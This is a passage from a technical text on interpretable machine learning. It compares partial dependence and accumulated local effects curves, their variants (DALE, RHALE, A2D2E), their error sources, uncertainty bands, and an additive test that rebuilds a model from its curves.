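For $f = x_1 \cdot x_2$ and the three rows from the first case, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), we use the intervals [1, 2] and (2, 3]. The first interval contains two rows, whose differences, 2 − 1 = 1 and 4 − 2 = 2, average 1.5. The second contains only the row (3, 3), with a difference of 9 − 6 = 3. Adding these averages up from zero gives an ALE curve with the values 0, 1.5 and 4.5. The table shifts the other two curves so that they also start at zero.

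| Curve | $x_1 = 1$ | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_1 = 3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PD | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| ALE | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| M plot | 0 | 3 | 8 |

PD uses all nine combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$, while ALE uses six and avoids the two corners furthest from the data, (1, 3) and (3, 1). With narrow intervals and many rows spread evenly along the diagonal, ALE would rise by 4 in total, half as much as the M plot. It rises by 0.5 more here because the second interval is coarse and its only row lies at its upper end.

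ALE still depends on how the model behaves just beside the data. The first case gave two other functions that fit the three rows perfectly. The ALE curve for $(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$ runs through 0, 1.5 and 4, and the curve for $x_2^2$ is flat. When features are perfectly correlated, ALE reflects whichever division of the effects the model happened to learn.

Step 4 also requires the feature's values to have an order. To compute an ALE curve for a feature such as marital status, an analyst has to order the categories, and the curve depends on the order chosen.

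### Computing costs and the census example

ALE needs 2n predictions, two per row, because each row belongs to only one interval. PD needs K · n predictions for K grid points, which is 25 times as many when K = 50. For two features at once, ALE needs 4n predictions, one for each corner of the cell that contains the row, while PD needs K²n, which is 625 times as many when K = 50.

Apley timed both methods on 1994 US census data for 30,162 people. A boosted tree model with 6,000 trees predicted the log-odds of earning more than $50,000 from 12 features.

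| Task | ALE | PD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One feature | 9 seconds, 500 intervals | 9 minutes, 100 grid points |
| Age and weekly hours together | 15 seconds, 50 by 50 cells | 35 minutes, 20 by 20 grid points |

The exact shortcuts for trees described in the bicycle case have since removed much of this advantage, but it remains for neural networks and other models.

PD and ALE gave nearly identical results here. The predicted odds of a high income rise with age until about 50 and then decline. They rise with education, most sharply at the bachelor's, master's and doctoral or professional degrees. They also rise with weekly working hours up to about 50, most steeply between 30 and 50.

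An ALE surface for two features is easy to misread because it shows only their interaction, without their separate effects. When weekly hours increase from 35 to 80, the surface rises by 0.3 for 25-year-olds and falls by 0.5 for 75-year-olds. Longer hours still raise the predicted odds at age 75. Apley adds the single-feature curve for hours back in and gets a rise of about 0.6 at that age. The same sum gives about 1.4 at age 25.

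Grömping (2020) shows in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models* how to use the ALE algorithm to speed up PD. An analyst shuffles the feature of interest among the rows, which removes its correlation with the other features, and then calculates ALE on the shuffled data. The result approximates the PD curve with only 2n predictions. Like PD, this method extrapolates, and it doesn't produce ICE curves.

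### Where PD and ALE disagree

PD and ALE have the same shape if the features are independent, or if the model is additive. They can differ when correlated features also interact. Take $f = x_1 \cdot x_2$, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. The mean of $x_2$ is zero, so PD(v) = v · 0 = 0 everywhere. For ALE, the slope in the direction of $x_1$ is $x_2$, and rows with $x_1 = z$ have an average $x_2$ of ρz. Therefore

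$$\text{ALE}(v) = \int \rho z \, dz - \text{constant} = \frac{\rho\,(v^2 - 1)}{2}$$

Apley prints ρ(v² − 1), but that is the formula for the centred M plot. His own definition gives ρ(v² − 1)/2, as do the general formulas of Grömping and of Liu and colleagues in *Model Interpretation*.

With ρ = 0.9, the ALE curve is U-shaped. Rows with $x_1$ near 2 have an average $x_2$ of 1.8, so a small increase in $x_1$ raises their predictions. Rows with $x_1$ near −2 have an average $x_2$ of −1.8, so the same increase lowers theirs. The PD curve is flat because it averages the slopes of all rows at every value of $x_1$, and these slopes cancel out.

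Apley suggests the U-shape might be more revealing than the flat line but doesn't press the point. He doubts that single-feature effects mean much when correlated features interact strongly, and calls the debate "largely academic" because an analyst should also look at the interaction.

Reading an ALE curve over long distances is also risky. In this example, the curve rises by 1.8 between $x_1 = 0$ and $x_1 = 2$. Over the same distance, the prediction for a row with $x_2 = 0$ doesn't change, while the prediction for a row with $x_2 = 1.8$ rises by 3.6. The ALE curve combines slopes from different rows at different values of $x_1$, so its total rise need not match the change for any fixed group of rows.

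Grömping considers this a serious defect. She uses the model

$$f = 200 + x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.1x_1x_2$$

with normally distributed features. The mean of $x_1$ is 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the mean of $x_2$ is 50 with a standard deviation of 5. Every ICE curve for $x_2$ is a straight line with slope $-0.5 + 0.1x_1$, and the PD curve has slope 0.5 whatever the correlation. Her formula for ALE gives these slopes:

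| Correlation | PD slope | ALE slope at $x_2 = 40$ | ALE slope at $x_2 = 50$ | ALE slope at $x_2 = 60$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.86 |

The ALE curve for $x_2$ bends, although each row's prediction is a straight line in $x_2$. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are negatively correlated, rows with a low $x_2$ tend to have a high $x_1$ and therefore a steeper slope. Grömping objects that ALE counts part of the interaction as an effect of $x_2$ alone, so ALE interaction surfaces lack that part. She adds that PD recovers the right shape for any product of a function of $x_1$ and a function of the other features, even when $x_1$ is correlated with those features. In her view, anyone who defends the bend in the ALE curve could defend M plots in the same way.

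She is right about the bend, but the comparison with M plots goes too far. If a model doesn't use a feature, every difference in the ALE calculation is zero, so the curve is flat. An M plot can slope steeply for such a feature.

*DALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou, 2022) favors ALE over PD. Its example is a model that returns $1 - x_1 - x_2$ if $x_1 + x_2$ is at most 1, and zero otherwise. In every row $x_1 = x_2$, and the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The ALE curve falls with slope −1 until $x_1 = 0.5$ and is then flat. The paper calls this the correct effect and calls the PD curve, $(1 - x_1)^2/2$, incorrect. But the function is known everywhere, so the PD curve contains no extrapolation error. It gives the exact average prediction if $x_1$ takes the same value in every row and $x_2$ keeps its original spread. ALE instead measures how predictions respond to small changes in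 $x_1$ in rows that already have about that value of $x_1$.

With trained models, extrapolation can matter more than this difference in meaning. Grömping trained random forests on 2,000 rows simulated from her formula with added noise. At a correlation of −0.9, a forest that considered one random feature at each split had an almost flat PD curve for $x_2$, while its ALE curve rose at roughly the true slope through the middle of the range and dipped slightly towards the ends, where there were few rows. A second forest that considered both features at each split had the same R² on the training data, 95.3%, but its mean squared error was 133 over a grid covering the whole range of both features, compared with 336 for the first forest. Grömping accepts that ALE did better in the middle, but she isn't confident that it always estimates something reasonable.

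Her alternative, a stratified PD plot, groups the rows by a feature correlated with the plotted one and draws each group's PD curve only over the values that occur in that group. She applied it to fuel economy data on 392 cars, where engine displacement and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90. Predicted miles per gallon fall with displacement, most steeply among the cars with the least horsepower and hardly at all among those with the most. A single PD or ALE curve would hide this difference. When features are correlated and interact, showing a few such curves seems better than choosing one average, although with many correlated features the groups would become too small.

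### Choosing the intervals

The choice of intervals affects the result more than the other settings do. Fritz, in *ALE Intervals, Piece-Wise Constant Models and Categorical Features*, notes that this choice is crucial, whereas centring cancels most of the influence of the starting value. Wide intervals move rows further from the data, and they hide bends because the estimated curve is a straight line within each interval. Narrow intervals leave few rows to average, which makes the curve noisy.

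DALE, a method from Gkolemis and colleagues, computes the model's slope at each row's own values instead of moving the rows. It then averages the slopes within each interval and multiplies by the interval's width. The intervals therefore affect only the averaging.

Chang and Chang (2025), in *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models*, compared the two methods on a known function of three features. Two of the features are strongly correlated, and the function changes rapidly where they differ by more than 1.2. The third makes the slopes vary widely between rows. The table gives the average error over 100 samples of 1,000 rows, along with the error of their own method, A2D2E:

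| Number of intervals | ALE | DALE | A2D2E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 79.97 | 3.15 | 3.14 |
| 5 | 10.03 | 1.62 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 4.64 | 3.09 | 3.08 |
| 40 | 5.00 | 5.01 | 4.99 |

With few intervals, ALE queries the function far from the data and does very badly. With 40 intervals, all three methods have too few rows per interval. Gkolemis and colleagues designed the function for their tests of DALE to amplify the errors from extrapolation, so the differences between the methods would usually be smaller. Chang and Chang point out that A2D2E has the lowest error for every number of intervals, but its lead over DALE is only 0.01 or 0.02, far less than the uncertainty in the results.

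DALE is also faster than ALE when plotting many features, because software can compute a neural network's slopes for all features in one pass. On a neural network trained on bicycle-rental data with 11 features, Gkolemis and colleagues needed 1.4 seconds for all the DALE curves and 10.9 seconds for the ALE curves. For a single feature, ALE was slightly faster.

They also report that DALE's curve for the hour of the day stayed accurate with as few as 15 intervals, while ALE's did not. This evidence is weaker because they had no true curve, so they compared against estimates made with 200 intervals. The hour takes only 24 values, so at least 176 of those intervals were empty.

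*RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) chooses the intervals automatically and allows their widths to vary. Slopes within an interval can differ because rows with the same feature value have different slopes, or because the average slope changes across the interval. Only the second kind of variation depends on where the intervals begin and end, so RHALE searches for the intervals that minimise the total measured variance of the slopes, weighted by width. It slightly favours intervals with many rows and by default requires each to contain at least a twentieth of the data.

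The main example for RHALE uses 100 rows from the simulation at the start of the depression-trial case, in which the slope for $X_2$ is −5 or +5 depending on the sign of $X_3$. Twenty equal intervals contain about five rows each, so the average slope in an interval can easily be 2 or more when it should be zero. RHALE merges them all into one interval and finds an average close to zero. It also draws a band around the curve to show how much the slopes differ, which here reveals two opposite effects that a plain ALE curve would not show.

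In the same example, slopes miss the effect of $X_3$, which is a single jump at zero. The slope is zero in every row, so Gkolemis and colleagues conclude that $X_3$ is unrelated to the output. ALE's differences would include the jump for every row in the interval around zero, and their wide spread would show that $X_3$ matters even if their average were zero.

### Querying more points around each row

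Slopes are even less useful for models that predict in steps, such as trees. A2D2E estimates them by querying points around each row. With p features, it places a small cube around the row, with a side of length δ, and predicts at all $2^p$ corners. The estimated slope for $x_1$ is

$$\frac{\text{mean prediction at corners with higher } x_1 - \text{mean prediction at corners with lower } x_1}{\delta}$$

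A2D2E then averages these slopes within intervals and accumulates the averages, as ALE does. The corners form a D-optimal design, so they make the coefficients of a locally fitted linear model as precise as points within the cube allow. The extra points reduce the influence of any single odd prediction, but a model with 11 features requires 2,048 predictions per row, compared with 22 for ALE to draw all 11 curves. With 20 features, A2D2E would need more than a million predictions per row.

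Chang and Chang tested the methods on six additive functions, for which PD and ALE have the same true curves. They trained a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts by averaging the outcomes of the most similar training rows, and measured how far each method's curves were from the truth. A2D2E had a lower error than ALE in all 18 combinations of function and correlation. The comparison with PD is more surprising:

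| Correlation of $x_1$ with each other feature | PD more accurate than ALE | PD more accurate than A2D2E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 of 6 functions | 6 of 6 functions |
| About 0.94 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| About 0.985 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The amount of noise in the simulation determines the correlations in the table. Chang and Chang call the middle setting low dependence, but its correlation is 0.94, which few analysts would consider low. Even there, PD was more accurate than ALE for half of the functions. PD averages over all rows at every point, while ALE had only a few rows in each of its 40 intervals, so ALE's curves varied more between samples (the next case examines this kind of error). Apley's experiments therefore don't justify always choosing ALE for correlated features.

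DALE did poorly in this test. For the function $x_1 + x_2^2$ with an irrelevant third feature, its error was about 0.20 at every level of correlation. Three flat lines would have had about the same error, and DALE probably produced flat lines, since a nearest-neighbour model has little or no slope at most points.

### Measuring importance with ALE

*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) turns ALE curves into importance scores. The simplest is the variance of a feature's ALE curve over the rows. For a linear effect with slope β and a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, this score is about $\beta^2/12$ for any reasonably fine set of intervals. Unlike the ALE score that Borgonovo and colleagues tested, it doesn't shrink as the intervals become narrower.

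Zhu and Apley argue that the conditional importance scores described in the previous case understate the importance of correlated features. Take a linear model with standard normal features, in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9 and $x_3$ is independent of both. If $x_1$ has a coefficient of 1 and $x_3$ has a coefficient of 0.5, the variance-based scores are:

| Score | $x_1$ | $x_3$ |
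| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional | $1^2 \cdot (1 - 0.9^2) = 0.19$ | 0.25 |
| ALE | 1 | 0.25 |

$x_3$ ranks first by conditional score, although a unit change in $x_1$ changes the prediction twice as much. A feature that the model doesn't use can also have a nonzero conditional Shapley value. If $x_2$ has a coefficient of zero in this model, its ALE score is zero, but its conditional Shapley score is still 0.20, compared with 0.39 for $x_1$.

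Hooker and colleagues preferred conditional scores because they avoid extrapolation, but Zhu and Apley consider understating a feature's importance just as serious a problem. The ALE score is more useful for auditing a given model, since it reflects how the model responds to each feature. An analyst deciding which measurements to stop collecting would learn more from a conditional score, because a feature that others can largely replace adds little to accuracy.

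Like a score based on the PD curve, the variance of the ALE curve misses effects that cancel out, such as that of $X_2$ in the RHALE example. Zhu and Apley therefore propose a second score, path ALE. It adds up the individual changes along many paths through the data, without averaging them first, and then measures the variance of the resulting curves. In their tests, when the model extrapolated well, path ALE gave much the same rankings as ordinary permutation and Shapley scores with far less computation. When the model extrapolated badly, its rankings were closer to the known effects than theirs.

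## Repeated fits to known functions: how much error the curves carry

Apley, and later Chang and Chang, checked their curves against formulas they had chosen. Such a check measures the total error but doesn't identify its source. A curve can be wrong because the model is wrong or because the analyst averaged over too few rows, and the two problems need different remedies. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, separate these sources for both PD and ALE. They also address whether the background rows should be the ones used to train the model or rows held out from training, which practitioners disagree about.

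### Four sources of error

Imagine repeating a whole analysis many times, each time with new data, a newly trained model f and a new PD curve. Write $f_0$ for the true function and $\text{PD}_0$ for its PD curve. At a value v, the mean squared error of the estimated curve $\widehat{\text{PD}}$ is

$$E\big[(\widehat{\text{PD}}(v) - \text{PD}_0(v))^2\big] = \text{bias}^2 + \text{Var}_f\big(E[\widehat{\text{PD}}(v) \mid f]\big) + E_f\big(\text{Var}[\widehat{\text{PD}}(v) \mid f]\big)$$

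The second term is the model variance, which arises because a new training sample produces a different model. The third is the estimation variance, which arises because new background rows give a different average for the same model. The bias is the gap between the average estimated curve and the true one. It has two parts, where $\text{PD}_f$ is the curve that model f would have with unlimited background rows:

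$$\text{bias} = \underbrace{E_f[\text{PD}_f(v)] - \text{PD}_0(v)}_{\text{model bias}} + \underbrace{E[\widehat{\text{PD}}(v)] - E_f[\text{PD}_f(v)]}_{\text{estimation bias}}$$

For PD, the model bias is the average of $E_f[f(v, c)] - f_0(v, c)$ over all combinations c of the other features' values. Errors of opposite sign cancel, but the average includes off-data points, where errors can be large and systematic. For ALE, the model bias depends only on errors in the small differences between predictions at the two ends of an interval. If a model overpredicts by the same amount at both ends, that error does not affect the ALE curve.

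PD has no estimation bias when it is computed on held-out rows, because the mean of a random sample equals the population mean on average. This reasoning doesn't apply to training rows, because the model was fitted to them. ALE can have estimation bias even on held-out rows if some intervals are empty or too wide.

### Why ALE needs more rows

The estimation variance of PD is the square of the standard error given in the bicycle case:

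$$\text{Var}[\widehat{\text{PD}}(v) \mid f] = \frac{1}{n}\,\text{Var}_c[f(v, c)]$$

If the feature of interest does not interact with any other feature, its centred ICE curves are identical, as in the depression-trial case, so centred PD has zero estimation variance.

ALE averages the differences within each interval and adds up the averages. Let $\sigma_k^2$ be the variance of the differences in interval k. With n/K rows in each of the K intervals, the variances add up to

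$$\sum_{k \le k(v)} \frac{\sigma_k^2}{n/K} = \frac{K}{n} \sum_{k \le k(v)} \sigma_k^2$$

plus a term for the chance allocation of rows to intervals. Again, $\sigma_k^2$ is zero without interactions.

How much the factor K matters depends on the model. In a smooth model, narrower intervals also make the differences smaller. If the feature runs from 0 to 1 and the slopes vary between rows with variance τ², each difference has variance τ²/K², and the variance of the accumulated sum is τ²/n at the upper end. In a tree, a jump at a threshold stays the same size however narrow the interval around it is. If the jump varies between rows with variance τ², ALE estimates it from only the n/K rows in that interval, so the estimate has variance Kτ²/n. PD uses all n rows, so with 100 intervals the ALE estimate of the jump has 100 times the variance of the PD estimate.

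Heiß and colleagues tested the formulas without a trained model by computing curves directly from the true functions, using 10 to 1,000,000 rows. For a feature with an interaction, PD's error fell roughly as 1/n, while ALE's fell more like K/n in small samples and 1/n in large ones. For a feature without interactions, PD's error was negligible at every sample size, while ALE needed at least as many rows as intervals to match that.

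### Three functions and four models

The main experiment used three functions:

- $x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$, with normally distributed features and a correlation of 0.9 between $x_1$ and $x_2$
- $10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3 - 0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5$, with independent features spread evenly between 0 and 1
- $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\cos\delta}$, the combined amplitude of two interfering waves, where a and b are the waves' own amplitudes and δ is the difference between their phases (the two amplitudes and two phases are independent features)

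Each data set also contained two irrelevant features and some noise. Heiß and colleagues trained boosted trees and a generalized additive model, which adds up smooth curves for single features. They also included smooth surfaces for pairs of features in the additive model so that it could represent interactions. They tuned one version of each model for accuracy on new data and deliberately made another overfit, so that it fitted the noise in its training rows. They used 1,250 or 10,000 rows and repeated everything 30 times with new data.

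They compared three ways of using the rows. The first trains the model on all the rows and also uses them as the background rows. The second trains on 80% and computes the curve on the remaining 20%. The third, five-fold cross-validation, trains on four fifths and computes the curve on the remaining fifth, repeats this for each fifth, and averages the five curves.

The true curves come from applying the PD and ALE calculations to the true function with 10,000 fresh rows. The true and estimated ALE curves used the same intervals, so the results leave out any error from intervals that are too wide.

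### Results for two correlated inputs

The table gives the mean squared error of the centred curves for $x_1$ in the first function, with tuned models and 1,250 rows.

| Curve and model | Training rows | Held-out 20% | Cross-validation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PD, boosted trees | 0.2807 | 0.3008 | 0.2950 |
| ALE, boosted trees | 0.0162 | 0.0471 | 0.0315 |
| PD, additive model with pairs | 0.0051 | 0.0089 | 0.0053 |
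| ALE, additive model with pairs | 0.0022 | 0.0148 | 0.0103 |

With the trees and training rows, PD's error is 17 times ALE's, but the two errors are measured against different true curves. The true PD curve is v, and the true ALE curve is $v + 0.45(v^2 - 1)$, which adds the U-shape derived in the previous case for $x_1 \cdot x_2$ at a correlation of 0.9. The trees therefore reproduce the true ALE curve well but the true PD curve badly.

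This doesn't make ALE the better description of $x_1$, because the true outcome in every row is a straight line in $x_1$, and the bend in the ALE curve is the kind Grömping objects to. Over the middle 96% of values, the mean squared gap between the true PD and ALE curves is about 0.19, so an analyst who wanted PD but read a perfect ALE curve would still have most of the trees' error.

Model bias causes nearly all of the PD error. On held-out rows, the trees' bias is 0.54, and its square accounts for 0.29 of the total error of 0.30. More data reduces the PD error only slowly. With 10,000 rows, the error on held-out rows is still 0.18 for PD, while for ALE it falls to 0.005.

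The additive model's PD error is tiny, so PD can be accurate even at a correlation of 0.9. This model has the same form as the true function, a sum of effects of single features and pairs, which helps it extrapolate correctly into the corners that contain no data. With real data, an analyst doesn't know whether the form is right. The ranking differs again for Chang and Chang's nearest-neighbour model, where PD beat ALE for half of their functions at a similar correlation.

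Predictive accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate a PD curve is. With 10,000 rows, the overfitted trees predicted new data less well than the tuned trees, but their PD error on held-out rows was lower for $x_1$ (0.10 versus 0.18) and higher for $x_2$ (0.27 versus 0.12).

Curves for weak features deserve extra caution. *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022), an earlier simulation study, found that PD curves were closest to the truth for important, uncorrelated features. As a feature became less important, the bias grew relative to the feature's effect, and the curve lost some of its distinctive shape.

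### Training rows, held-out rows or cross-validation

The usual argument for using held-out rows is that an overfitted model has partly memorised its training rows. This matters for permutation importance, which on training rows compares predictions with outcomes the model was trained on. It affects PD and ALE less because they use no outcomes once the model is trained.

Heiß and colleagues found that the bias of PD did not differ systematically between the three strategies, even for overfitted models. For the tuned trees with 10,000 rows, the bias for $x_1$ was 0.414 on training rows, 0.420 on held-out rows and 0.422 with cross-validation. The number of rows mattered more, and holding out 20% of 1,250 rows leaves 1,000 for training and only 250 for the curve.

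The overfitted trees on the second function show the cost. The estimation variance of PD for $x_1$ was 0.0029 with 1,250 background rows and 0.0146 with 250, five times as much, as the formula predicts. The total variance shows how much more ALE suffers:

| Total variance for $x_1$, overfitted trees | Training rows | Held-out 20% | Cross-validation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PD | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.046 |
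| ALE | 1.02 | 4.66 | 0.66 |

With about 100 intervals, 250 rows average 2.5 per interval, and about 8% of the intervals are empty by chance. If the software treats the curve as unchanged across an empty interval, the ALE curve is about 8% too flat. For $x_1$ in the first function, this would cause a bias of 0.08 to 0.09, close to the tuned additive model's bias of 0.08 on held-out rows. Each cross-validation curve also uses only 250 rows, so averaging five of them doesn't remove the bias. This bias probably explains why training rows gave the lowest ALE errors in the first table.

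Cross-validation helps most when a model overfits, because averaging five models smooths out their individual errors. For well-tuned models, it changes the PD error little. The resulting curve describes the average of five models other than the one in use, so it is better suited to studying real-world relationships than to auditing the model in use. Okoli (2024), in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques*, recommends computing the curves from the final model and the full data set, since developers normally retrain a model on all the data before deployment.

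The variances also reveal false interactions. In the second function, $x_4$ has no interactions, so its centred PD curve should have no estimation variance. With the overfitted trees its estimation variance was 0.0029, the same as for $x_1$, because the trees had learned interactions that don't exist. With the tuned trees it was 0.0001.

The evidence for using training rows comes from simulations, because the proofs about bias require held-out rows. Heiß and colleagues used at most seven features, two kinds of model and only one function with correlated features. They did not test background rows from a different population than the training rows. Some of their estimates are also rough. For ALE, their estimate of the estimation variance sometimes exceeded the total variance, which is impossible for the true values.

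### Drawing an uncertainty band

With real data there is no known function to compare with, but an analyst can still estimate the variance. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, describe two kinds of band. The first keeps the model fixed and uses the spread of the ICE curves at each grid value:

$$\widehat{\text{Var}}\big[\widehat{\text{PD}}(v)\big] = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f(v, c_i) - \widehat{\text{PD}}(v)\big)^2$$

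The band extends about two standard errors above and below the curve. It covers only the estimation variance, so it becomes very narrow with many background rows, even if another training sample would have produced a quite different model. It is appropriate for an audit of one model but too narrow for conclusions about the world.

The second kind of band requires retraining:

1. Draw a training sample from the data, either a bootstrap sample (n rows drawn with replacement) or a random 63.2% of the rows.
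2. Train a new model on it and compute its PD curve on the rows left out.
3. Repeat this m times and average the m curves.
4. Estimate the variance of the average at each grid value with

$$\widehat{\text{Var}}\big[\overline{\text{PD}}(v)\big] = \left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{n_2}{n_1}\right) \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{d=1}^{m} \big(\widehat{\text{PD}}_d(v) - \overline{\text{PD}}(v)\big)^2$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of rows used for training and for the curve. The usual formula for the variance of a mean has only the 1/m term because it assumes independent samples. The m training samples overlap heavily, and the term $n_2/n_1$ roughly corrects for this. With 15 models and training samples that each contain 63.2% of the rows, the bracket is 0.067 + 0.582 instead of 0.067, which makes the band about three times as wide.

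Molnar and colleagues tested the correction on a linear and a nonlinear function, with linear models, single trees and random forests. The table shows how often a nominal 95% band contained its target, the average curve over all possible training samples.

| How the 15 models got their data | Without correction | With correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrap samples | 38–59% | 86–98% |
| Random 63.2% of the rows | 33–51% | 80–95% |
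| New data for every model | 95% | not needed |

Training more models makes the band narrower but adds no new data, so coverage got worse as the number of models rose from 2 to 30. The bands were wide with fewer than about 10 models, and their width changed little beyond about 20. Molnar and colleagues recommend about 15 as a compromise. They also mention a more exact method based on nested cross-validation, which can take up to 1,000 times as much computation.

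Retraining a model can change how one reads its curve. In the version published in 2023, Molnar and colleagues use a random forest to predict heart disease for 918 patients. An M plot for age from a single forest has a bump around 50. Averaging over 15 forests makes the bump smoother and the band wider, so part of the bump came from the particular fit. In the Portuguese school data, Freiesleben and colleagues likewise attribute most of the uncertainty to the model and little to the averaging.

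Some models, such as linear regression and Gaussian processes, provide uncertainty estimates, so an analyst can draw a band around the curve without retraining. These bands include the model variance but leave out the estimation variance. In a test by Molnar and colleagues, such bands for a linear model of the correct form contained the true partial dependence value only about 35% of the time. Much of the missing uncertainty is probably in the height of the curve, and centring the curve would remove that part.

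### Bands for ALE

The intervals for ALE usually come from the quantiles of the data, so each bootstrap sample would produce different intervals, and the curves couldn't be combined into a band. Okoli therefore sets the intervals once, from the full data set, and uses them for every sample.

Okoli uses average mathematics scores from 160 schools to compare resampling the rows with a fixed model against retraining the model on every sample. With the fixed model, only the curve for students' socioeconomic status had a wide band. Retraining generally made the bands much wider. The curve for the proportion of girls had seemed to decline, but after retraining it could not be distinguished from the effect of a random column anywhere along its range. Okoli considers a fixed model acceptable when the data set is large and developers have already validated the model on separate rows, and counts most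 data sets under 2,000 rows as small.

These bands span the middle 95% of the retrained models' curves, so adding models doesn't narrow them. If the variation is roughly normal, they extend about 1.96 standard deviations of the individual curves in each direction. The corrected formula of Molnar and colleagues gives about 1.73 standard deviations with 15 models and 63.2% samples, so the two methods produce bands of similar width.

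### Errors outside the band

Missing values add uncertainty that most bands ignore. In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) removed up to 40% of the values from simulated data and filled the gaps in different ways. Filling each gap once made the bands too narrow, because the calculation treats the filled-in values as if they had been observed. Filling the gaps many times with different plausible values and combining the results usually brought the coverage close to 95%. Using 40 filled-in data sets and 15 models for each takes 600 models.

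Retraining one kind of model also doesn't show how much the curve depends on the kind of model chosen. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) averages the PD curves of all models whose accuracy is close to the best and draws a bootstrap band by resampling the models. But this band shows the uncertainty in the average curve, so adding more models can narrow it even if their curves differ. Plotting the individual curves would show those differences.

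Resampling cannot reveal a bias that all the models share. In the correlated example, the tuned trees' PD curves for $x_1$ on held-out rows had a standard deviation of about 0.11 between repetitions, so a perfectly calculated 95% band would extend about 0.22 in each direction. The average curve was typically off by 0.54. The tuned additive model's curve was close to the truth, so plotting both models' curves would have shown a discrepancy that neither band could explain.

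## Twenty-two data designs: rebuilding a model from its curves

Even with real data, where the true function is unknown, an analyst can check how much of the trained model the curves describe. If each curve correctly shows what its feature does to the prediction, adding up the curves should reproduce the prediction. Britton used this idea to compare VINE with PD. In September 2026, Selbæk and Hammer developed it into a general test in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* and applied it to PD, ALE and two other popular methods, SHAP and LIME.

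### Adding up the curves

For each feature j, compute the PD curve from the training rows and subtract its mean over those rows, which leaves a centred curve $c_j$. To rebuild the prediction for a new row, read each centred curve at the row's own value and add the readings to the mean prediction $\bar f$:

$$g(x) = \bar f + \sum_j c_j(x_j)$$

The score is the R² between g and the model's predictions on held-out rows. A score of 1 means the curves reproduce the model perfectly, and 0 means they do no better than its mean prediction. The calculation fits nothing except the mean. Selbæk and Hammer decided against training a second model on the curve readings, because a flexible one could recover information that the curves don't contain.

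Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and both average zero. For $f = x_1 + x_2$, each PD curve is a line with slope 1, and adding the curves recovers every prediction. For $f = x_1 \cdot x_2$, both PD curves are flat at zero, as in the ALE case. The prediction for a row with the values 2 and −1 is −2, but the curves give 0 for this row and every other row, so the score is 0.

Most models lie between these extremes. If both features also have variance 1, then $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ has variance 3. The curves recover the first two terms but not the product, so the score is 2/3.

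### Why the sum is the best additive summary

When the features are independent, no additive function is closer to the model f in mean squared error than g. The proof starts from r = f − g, the part of the prediction that the curves miss.

1. With independent features, fixing $x_j$ at v doesn't change the distribution of the others. The PD curve at v therefore equals the average prediction among rows with $x_j = v$, and the other centred curves still average zero among those rows.
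2. The average of r among those rows is then $\text{PD}_j(v) - \bar f - c_j(v) = 0$. This holds for every feature and every value.
3. Any competing additive function equals g + d, where d is a constant plus functions of single features. Because of step 2, the average of r · d is zero, so

$$E[(f - g - d)^2] = E[r^2] + E[d^2] \ge E[r^2]$$

The result itself is older. *Additive models in high dimensions* already notes that an additive approximation of this kind is optimal for independent variables but not necessarily for dependent ones. Selbæk and Hammer use it to define the share of the model's variance that is additive:

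$$R^2_{\text{add}} = 1 - \frac{E[(f - g)^2]}{\text{Var}(f)}$$

With independent features, the rest of the variance comes from interactions, which single-feature curves cannot show. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) describes an earlier measure that uses ALE curves to calculate the share of variance that single-feature effects leave unexplained.

The additive share is a useful warning to print next to a PD plot. In the simulation that opened the depression-trial case, the share is only 0.16%, so the curves omit nearly everything the model does. But a high share doesn't rule out interactions. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and each takes the values 1, 2 and 3 equally often, the product $x_1 \cdot x_2$ is 92% additive, because most of its variation is a steady rise with each feature.

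### What correlation changes

Step 1 of the proof fails when features depend on each other. The average prediction among rows with $x_j = v$ also reflects the features that vary with $x_j$, and the other centred curves no longer average zero among those rows.

This does no harm if the model is additive, since its centred PD curves are then exactly its own components, whatever the correlation. With interactions, the damage can be severe. Take $f = x_1 \cdot x_2$ again, with standard normal features and a correlation of 0.9. Both PD curves are still flat and recover nothing. But the product can be rewritten as

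$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1^2 + x_2^2) - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2)^2,$$

and the last term is small because the two features stay close together. The best additive function reproduces 99% of the variance. The ALE curves, which are U-shaped here, reproduce 98%.

Statisticians have extended the decomposition to dependent features. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) credits Hooker with recasting it in 2007 as a constrained optimisation problem. *midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) presents software that fits the closest additive function to a model's predictions by least squares. In Apley's simulation with $x_1 + x_2^2$, the software's curves closely matched ALE and the true effects in all 50 runs. The software can also include terms for pairs of features. For a neural network trained on ten features, a summary with all pairs left 0.1% of the variance of the predictions unexplained on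 the training rows and 0.5% on new rows.

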